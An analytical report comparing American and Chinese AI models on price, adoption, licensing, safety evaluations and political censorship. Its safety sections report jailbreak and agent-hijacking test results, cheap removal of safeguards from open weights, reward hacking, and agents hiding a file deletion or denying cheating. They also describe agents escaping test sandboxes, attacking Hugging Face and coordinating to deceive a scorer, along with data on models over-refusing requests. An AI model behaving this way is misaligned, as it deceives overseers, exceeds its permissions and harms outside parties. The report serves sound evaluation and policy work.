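Suppose a cheap model costs $4 per million output tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in five. Each attempt costs $0.40, so a finished task costs $2.00 on average. An expensive model costs $40 per million output tokens but uses only 30,000 per attempt and succeeds four times in five. Each attempt costs $1.20, so a finished task costs $1.50 on average. If an employee also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the average cost per finished task rises to $27 for the cheap model and $7.75 for the expensive one.

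Models with the same list price can also differ greatly in what they cost to use. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are both priced at $8 and $40, but OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose the test for its own launch, so the result probably favors Astra, but it shows that list price may be a poor guide to the cost of a task. That cost can vary even for a single model, because the model may use more tokens, at the same price per token, when a user asks for more reasoning effort.

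### Comparing the same tasks

UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of American and Chinese models on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.28.

The table below compares these ratios with the ratios of list prices. Apidog lists the same rates for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and V4-Pro was at its lowest price when UK AISI calculated its figures. *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator*, an unofficial guide, lists Opus 4.8 at $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The calculation assumes the same prices for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

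| American price divided by Chinese price | Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.7 | 29 |
| Input | 3.6 | 11 |
| Cached input | 1.9 | 138 |
| Finished task | 2.5 | 45 |

Estimates based only on output prices would have overstated the saving from GLM-5.2 by more than a third and slightly understated the saving from V4-Pro. Cached input probably explains most of this. In UK AISI's long simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, or $0.85 per million. That is close to the cached price and far below the ordinary input price, so most of the tokens must have been earlier work that the model was rereading. Cached text cost about half as much with GLM-5.2 as with Opus, and less than a hundredth as much with V4-Pro.

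The ratio of 45 is out of date, because DeepSeek has since raised its cached price more than its other prices. If V4-Pro used the same tokens today, Opus 4.5 would cost 7 to 29 times as much off-peak and 4 to 15 times as much at peak, depending on the mix of tokens. UK AISI left out tasks that either model sometimes failed, so its figures do not include the cost of retrying.

Caching now reduces the price advantage of GLM-5.3 as well, because cached input costs less with Fable 5.2. At list prices, a session in which an agent rereads 10 million cached tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and writes 100,000 costs $10.00 with Fable 5.2 and $3.74 with GLM-5.3, before any fee for storing text in the cache. This makes the American model 2.7 times as expensive for that session, rather than nine times.

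CAISI found a much smaller difference when it compared V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in May 2026. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. At list prices, V4-Pro charged more than twice as much for new input but less for output and much less for cached input, so which model was cheaper depended partly on the mix of tokens.

CAISI compared V4-Pro's cost only with GPT-5.4 mini's. It had excluded every American model that cost significantly more per token than V4-Pro or did significantly worse on public tests, and GPT-5.4 mini was the only one left. This choice is open to objection because a comparison that excludes the more expensive models can't show how much cheaper V4-Pro is than a typical American model. The comparison is still useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest model of a given quality, since the two models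 had similar overall scores.

The cost of a run depended as much on its date as on the choice of model. DeepSeek's rate cut lowered the cost of every V4-Pro run by three quarters. At the new rates, V4-Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven tests, assuming GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed the same.

### Running a model on one's own computers

An organization that downloads an open-weight model pays for chips, electricity, security, monitoring and maintenance instead of paying per token. Most of these costs are the same whether the model is busy or idle. Suppose a company pays $40 an hour to rent a server that can produce 20 million tokens an hour. A million tokens cost $2 if the server is always busy and $20 if it is busy a tenth of the time. The higher figure is several times what Z.ai charges for GLM-5.3.

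Running a model on one's own machines therefore saves money mainly for organizations with heavy, steady demand. Others may accept the extra cost to keep their data private. Shao and Graylin argue in *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) that most users would rather pay a host to run the model. Hosts spread the cost of their machines over many customers, and an American customer can choose an American host to keep its data in the country.

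### Why the Chinese models are cheap

One cause is efficient design. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, another mixture-of-experts model, uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. Prices at outside hosts suggest that this design saves money. Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models, listed the July version of V4-Flash at $0.18 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.66 off-peak for the same version. Doubleword pays for its own computers, but it does not have to recover the cost of training the model, and it mainly sells batch processing to customers who can wait.

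Doubleword's price also shows the effect of competition. Any host can offer a model with a permissive license, so a developer that charges much more than the model costs to run will lose customers to those hosts. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may sell their models, so they can charge more while customers see no good substitute. But they still respond to competition. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, when cheap Chinese models were already popular with American developers.

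Losses and subsidies may lower prices further. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China say leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. But a company can profit on every token and still lose money overall because of research and training costs. Showing that a developer sells below cost would require knowing its running costs. Shao and Graylin reject the accusation that China is "dumping" cheap models and attribute the low prices to the chip shortage, which forced developers to economize.

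Lighter safeguards could also explain part of the difference. Anthropic filters requests to Fable 5.2 and monitors its use, which takes computing power and staff. Anyone hosting GLM-5.3 can skip the filters and monitoring. Nobody appears to have measured how much safeguards add to the price of a token, but indirect evidence suggests they add little. Anthropic lowered the price of its top model by 20% while keeping strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI made the same cut while tightening its safeguards against hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

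The price of GPT-6 Luna can be used to estimate an upper limit on the cost of screening. If OpenAI screens requests to Luna as it does those to Astra, and does not sell Luna at a loss, screening must cost less than Luna's full price of $0.50 per million output tokens. By comparison, the price difference between Fable 5.2 and GLM-5.3 is $35.60. The estimate is only suggestive, because OpenAI may well screen the weaker model less. It also leaves out the cost of testing before release and the cost to customers whose legitimate requests the filters block or pass to a weaker model.

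### How widely people use Chinese models

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. In July 2026 its five most used models were all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens used by American companies there. Another estimate put the share at 63% in early July, up from less than 10% a year before.

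By mid-September the most used model was American again. GPT-5.6 Luna processed 18.2 trillion tokens in a week, about six weeks after its price cut. The next five models were Chinese, and Li calculates that Chinese models processed 68% of the top 20's tokens. Luna's rise suggests that many of these customers were choosing by price and would switch back for a better offer.

A developer's share of tokens can differ widely from its share of revenue or users. If Chinese models cost an average of $1 per million tokens and the others cost $10, a 68% share of tokens would bring in only 18% of the revenue. One programmer with a team of agents can use more tokens than thousands of people who chat. Models that write long answers also gain token share without gaining customers.

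OpenRouter's customers are unusual too, since they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. The figures omit people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic, which makes the American share look too small. They also omit companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, which hides some use of Chinese models.

Downloads reflect some of that hidden use. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to the House report as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But many people download a model, try it once and never use it again. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, August 2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large businesses. Several executives told Kulp they were experimenting.

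### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The two House committees obtained documents and briefings from three American companies that use Chinese models. Their report warns of security risks and presents the companies as examples, not a representative sample.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company "relies heavily" on Qwen for customer service. Airbnb later described its use of Chinese models as "limited" and said it mostly used American ones, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Both could be accurate if customer service is a small part of Airbnb's AI use, but the company also had reason to play down Qwen once Congress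 was investigating.

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, reported 25 families of Chinese models in real use, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that one model built into a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but most of the others could be replaced almost immediately. DoorDash also uses American models. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's AI research lab had written that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it used before. Fable 5's list price was twice that of Opus 4.8, so if DoorDash had been using Opus, the saving from Fable 5 must have come from fewer tokens or fewer failures.

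Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it launched the model, and the connection became public only after an outside developer found it. One of Anysphere's founders later called the omission "a miss". The company now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" but has set no timetable, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

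Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how many companies use Chinese models, and a developer may earn nothing from a heavily used model.

### New license terms

Some Chinese developers have begun to place more conditions on large commercial users. Under Moonshot's license for Kimi K3, a company that earns more than $20 million in 12 months from selling access to models must sign a separate agreement. Alibaba has a similar requirement for Qwen3.8-Max, with a threshold of $50 million a year. MiniMax requires attribution for any commercial use of its M3 model, and written approval for companies with revenue above $20 million a year. DeepSeek still uses the MIT License for V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, and Tencent uses the equally simple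 Apache 2.0 license for a preview of its Hy4 model.

Most of these terms target hosts that resell a model. A company that uses Kimi K3 only for its own staff is exempt, according to TechInformed. The exemption does not cover a company that shows the model's answers to outsiders, for example through a customer-service assistant. Such a company must display Moonshot's branding if its product exceeds certain thresholds for users or revenue.

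The new terms could eventually raise prices for everyone. If large hosts have to pay Moonshot, they will find it harder to undercut Moonshot's service, and competition between hosts will do less to keep prices down. A developer can also put stricter terms on its next model. Customers could keep using the version they have already downloaded, but it would fall further behind with each new release.

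## How safe the models are when tested

Neither country's models are safer on every test. American closed models have generally been better at withholding help with hacking and biology, partly because their developers screen requests. But Chinese models refused more harmful requests in a test designed for schools, and American models had the two worst results in a December 2026 comparison of how often agents cheat.

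### Four meanings of "safe"

People call a model safe for at least four reasons:

- It refuses harmful requests.
- It keeps refusing when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around its trained refusals.
- It resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a document or other data that an agent reads while working for someone else.
- It behaves honestly on a task, and doesn't cheat and then report success.

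Refusals that hold up under jailbreaks protect the public from malicious users. Resistance to hijacking protects the user from outsiders, and honesty protects the user from the model's own misbehavior. A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, yet it never refused to develop a software attack.

Anyone can modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its protections may not survive the changes. Most tests cover only the model as its developer released it.

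### Refusing harmful requests

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, which state no malicious purpose. The model had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when the request does not sound malicious. Refusing all such work would also hinder security staff, who develop attacks to find out which flaws are dangerous.

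Newer Chinese models have behaved similarly. In the joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or carrying out offensive operations. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, according to Pogorelec.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 did refuse many requests in CAISI's test, and the likely reason for the difference is that CAISI's 30 requests stated a bad purpose, while SaferAI's tasks resembled the technical work that GLM-5.2 also accepted from CAISI.

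In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A model that gave detailed but useless answers would therefore look as dangerous as one that gave real help.

For these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that the public encounters. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, as someone who downloads them might. This compares the two ways of using a model realistically, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of filtering. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, where Z.ai can screen requests.

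Other results in the same report suggest that filtering matters a great deal. With only their model-level safeguards on, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38% and 41% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2, so their trained refusals did not stop them from doing much of this work. If Anthropic or OpenAI published these models' weights, downloaded copies might help with attacks nearly as readily as GLM-5.2 does.

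*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on their suitability for schools, produced the opposite ranking. The test includes 250 requests that a model should decline. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 refused between 94.7% and 99.0% of them. The three American models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused between 39.5% and 50.4%.

Part of that gap reflects Chinese norms. Jiang and colleagues separated content that is sensitive in China from content that is harmful anywhere, and the gap between the two groups was 28.9 percentage points larger on the content sensitive in China. Refusing to discuss Chinese politics does not show that a model will refuse to help a criminal. But the Chinese models also refused more of the requests that were harmful anywhere, so they do have some safeguards.

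Models with higher safety scores tended to score lower on practical teaching, so refusing more did not make them better for schools overall. The correlation across the nine models was −0.83, where −1 means that one score always falls in step as the other rises. A model that refuses readily may also refuse reasonable requests, a familiar problem that fits this result, but nine models are too few to establish a general rule.

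### Holding up under jailbreaks

GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. CAISI tried 30 of them and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with few of the malicious hacking requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. CAISI called the model moderately robust in both hacking and biology.

Anthropic reported a much worse result for GLM-5.3. In its simulated tests, simple attacks got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

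Weak safeguards matter more in GLM-5.3 than in earlier Chinese models because it is better at hacking. On ExploitBench, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. In 100 tasks based on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 fully took over the program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

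An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. Citing Anthropic's analysis, *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its findings support its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Its comparison also favors Claude, because Claude had system-level safeguards and Anthropic knows its own defenses well. Attacks that work on GLM-5.3 and fail on Claude do not show how Claude would fare against attacks designed for it. But outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's claims about it, and Irregular independently found that the model did not refuse offensive work.

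Some closed American models are also easy to jailbreak. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one each time.

Newer closed models resist most single attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests whether jailbreaks can extract help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt succeeds:

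| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small chances add up if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 77%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why account bans are useful. OpenAI can ban a user after a few suspicious requests, while nobody can stop a person from making thousands of attempts on a downloaded model.

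### Attacks on agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can send money, delete files or forward private records. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. The tests included 1,878 direct attacks, in which the user was the attacker, and another 1,998 tasks in which an outsider tried to hijack an innocent user's agent.

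Nearly all the agents refused when the researchers simply stated the malicious goal, so the direct attacks mainly measured resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieved the malicious goal, such as completing an unauthorized payment. Some agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software carried out the harmful action and then refused, so a test based only on the final message would have counted those cases as safe.

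The agent software is the program that connects a model to its tools and runs its work step by step. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often each agent completed ordinary tasks:

| Model | Agent software | Direct attacks | Hijackings | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 59.6% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 28.9% | 17.7% | 86.3% |
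| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 58.8% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 51.0% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 47.9% | 55.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 26.9% | 25.2% | 80.8% |

When run in the same software, V4-Pro was more vulnerable to both kinds of attack than either OpenAI model. But the software mattered about as much as the model. Replacing V4-Pro with GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw reduced the success rate of direct attacks by 21 percentage points, and moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw reduced it by 20.

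Chen and colleagues' choice of attacks may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. They kept attacks that had already worked on a trial agent, such as GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's software. These attacks may work especially well on closely related agents, such as GPT-5.2 in the same software. V4-Pro still did worse than GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw.

An agent's vulnerability to hijacking also depends on the kind of task. In OpenClaw, hijackers succeeded against V4-Pro in 9.5% of coding tasks and 76.6% of legal tasks. GPT-5.2 was safer than V4-Pro overall, but hijackers succeeded against it in 65.3% of coding tasks. The overall averages could therefore mislead a company choosing a coding agent.

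CAISI's hijacking test produced a more favorable result for a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents, and tried to make it carry out four kinds of malicious task. It selected the best of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is less certain because CAISI ran the tailored attacks on only one malicious task.

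*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's hijacking test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia. The article also reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the hardest to hijack. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro, however, had the highest hijacking rate in DTap. The two tests use different attacks, so their results can't show how much Google improved, but they do show that one company's models can rank very differently from one test to another.

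### Cheating on tasks

An agent can do harm even when nobody attacks it, for example through reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the user asked an agent to free up storage space. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan measured how often this happened in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The rates below are from Gray Swan and Faisal:

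| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The open-weight group includes models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The Chinese models therefore cheated far more often than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but less often than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between Google's best and worst models was larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the worst open-weight model.

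These rates are imprecise. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the best models and the open-weight group is too wide for this imprecision to explain. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in staying on good terms with them.

Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3. The model repeatedly output code reproduced from memory after being told not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking because the model reached the expected answer by breaking a rule central to the test. Pogorelec gives no comparable rate for American models, so the finding doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 disobeys explicit instructions more often than they do.

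UK AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A developer or customer who relies on a model's own account of its work would miss such cases.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, and all but one cheated. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. A strict warning against cheating reduced the share of runs that involved cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four.

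Cheating also makes capability scores less reliable, since a model can appear better at hacking than it is. In Kouremetis' tests, cheating inflated one model's pass rate as much as fivefold. Cheating may also be a sign of deeper problems. According to Faisal, research Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### After the weights are public

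Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, even if the model resists jailbreaks well. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts and did not modify it, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which would deter casual users more than organized criminal groups.

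This applies equally to American open-weight models. OpenAI can't stop someone from modifying a copy of gpt-oss-120b, just as Z.ai can't with GLM-5.3. The danger depends on what the model can do once its refusals are gone, so a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one with imperfect safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights matters less for hijacking and honesty. A company that uses GLM-5.2 as an office assistant has no reason to remove its protection against instructions planted by outsiders. The company can also add filters, train the model further and test the exact copy it will use. The Next Web reports that the French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images according to rules written in ordinary language. Such filters protect a company's customers, but a criminal who runs a model privately will leave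 them out.

Developers of closed models can also fix a newly discovered weakness for every customer at once, whereas Z.ai cannot change the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

### Country, openness or developer?

Most comparisons are between closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones. A difference between these groups could come from the developers' country, how they release their models, or how much work particular companies put into safety. Testing the less common combinations, open-weight American models and closed Chinese ones, helps separate these explanations.

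| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **American** | Refusal: Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish its hacking test; three models refused 39.5% to 50.4% of the requests in ELBench. Direct attacks in DTap: 26.9% to 58.8% succeeded. Cheating in Gray Swan's test: 0.8% to 62.8%. | Direct attacks in DTap: 46.5% succeeded against gpt-oss-120b. Hijacking in Gray Swan's test: 94.3% success against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts. Cheating: Nvidia's result falls between 16.6% and 44.1%. |
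| **Chinese** | Refusal: ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro refused 61.1% of the requests in ELBench. | Refusal: GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks; three models refused 94.7% to 99.0% in ELBench. Direct attacks in DTap: 59.6% succeeded against V4-Pro. Cheating: results for Z.ai and Moonshot fall between 16.6% and 44.1%. |

A developer's country alone explains little of the difference in safety test results. Nvidia and OpenAI are both American, but Nvidia's open-weight model cheated many times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In a public jailbreak contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

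Openness clearly affects misuse, but it does not determine how well a developer trains a model to refuse requests. In ELBench, the closed Chinese model refused far fewer requests than the three open-weight ones. Openness was also a poor predictor of safety in the SciHazard benchmark.

DTap provides weaker evidence about openness than it first appears to. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-source models are easier to misuse directly, but they tested only two such models. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, resisted direct attacks more often than the closed models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did in the same software. In tasks that involved a computer's files, direct attacks succeeded 70% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and about 84% of the time against each of the closed models.

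These figures also don't show that gpt-oss-120b was safer than the closed models, because it completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues found that it complied with most attacks but often failed to finish them. A more capable model that complied as often would have done more damage. A fair comparison of agents has to account for how well they do ordinary tasks.

The developer seems to matter more than the country, at least for honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, while two other American companies had the highest. But results also varied widely within a single developer, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. It therefore makes more sense to compare specific models in specific software, noting whether filters are used.

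The biggest gap in the evidence is in results for closed Chinese models and the Chinese developers' own services. ByteDance's model is the only clear example in the table, and its result comes from a single test. Without more such results, nobody can say how Chinese system-level safeguards compare with American ones.

### Incidents outside the tests

Several American models have attacked real targets during safety or capability tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped from an environment that should have been isolated. They attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, while looking for answers to the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The attack became public on July 16, when Hugging Face reported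 it, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

A model that does not refuse hacking work can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the same systems can fend off millions of further attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

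UK AISI reported a similar problem in August. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests. The agents took unauthorized actions online and showed signs of deception, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

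Chinese agents have escaped from test environments too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a republished *WIRED* article, reports that independent security researchers described one such case involving Moonshot's Kimi K3. Such escapes are failures of alignment as well as containment, because nobody instructed the agents to leave.

Attackers reportedly used a DeepSeek model against financial firms in South Korea, but this does not show that the attack depended on the model. A skilled group might have succeeded without AI or with an American model.

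Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, Lambert takes this as evidence against banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that the immediate danger was smaller than Anthropic's warning suggested. But a month is a short time to plan and detect a serious attack, and investigators may never learn which model a criminal used on a private server.

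The number of known incidents is a poor basis for comparing the safety of American and Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine records of what their agents did and have disclosed some of the failures. Z.ai has no records from downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. A longer list of American incidents may mean that American agents misbehave more, that more people use them, or that their developers are better able to detect misbehavior.

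## Political censorship and the fear of hidden behaviour

Chinese models often repeat the Chinese government's positions or refuse to discuss them. Some American officials and researchers worry that these models also contain hidden behavior that would serve Beijing, such as writing insecure code for its opponents. Tests have confirmed the censorship, and some have found weaker code when a request mentions certain groups. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer caused the weaker code on purpose.

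### Three meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" can refer to at least three things:

- The model does what its user intends. Asked for a website, it writes one that works.
- The model keeps to its developer's safety rules, for example by refusing to help build a weapon.
- The model keeps to a state's political line, for example by calling Taiwan a part of China.

AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" in the first two senses. CAISI uses it in the political sense when it gives models a "CCP alignment score" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The senses can overlap because Chinese law requires developers to enforce the political line, so a model that censors an answer may be doing what its developer intended.

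In December 2025, CAISI called R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Yet R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The original R1 refused 45% of requests to write ordinary code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

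### Measuring agreement with the Party

CAISI asks a model open-ended questions and compares its answers with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The first version of the test had 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The score is the average percentage of talking points that the model agrees with. For example, an answer that agreed with one of a question's four talking points would score 25%.

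A model that scored 26% might have agreed with about a quarter of the talking points in every answer, or with all of them in a quarter of its answers. The score therefore isn't the percentage of answers that the model censored. A flat refusal agrees with no talking points, so by this definition it could score as low as a frank answer.

On CAISI's censorship test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had a similar score in Chinese. On an earlier version of the test, DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI added questions and talking points before it tested Kimi, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.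 CAISI gave no censorship score in its May 2026 report on V4-Pro.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the testing company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and they often endorsed official positions but sometimes criticized the government. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation.

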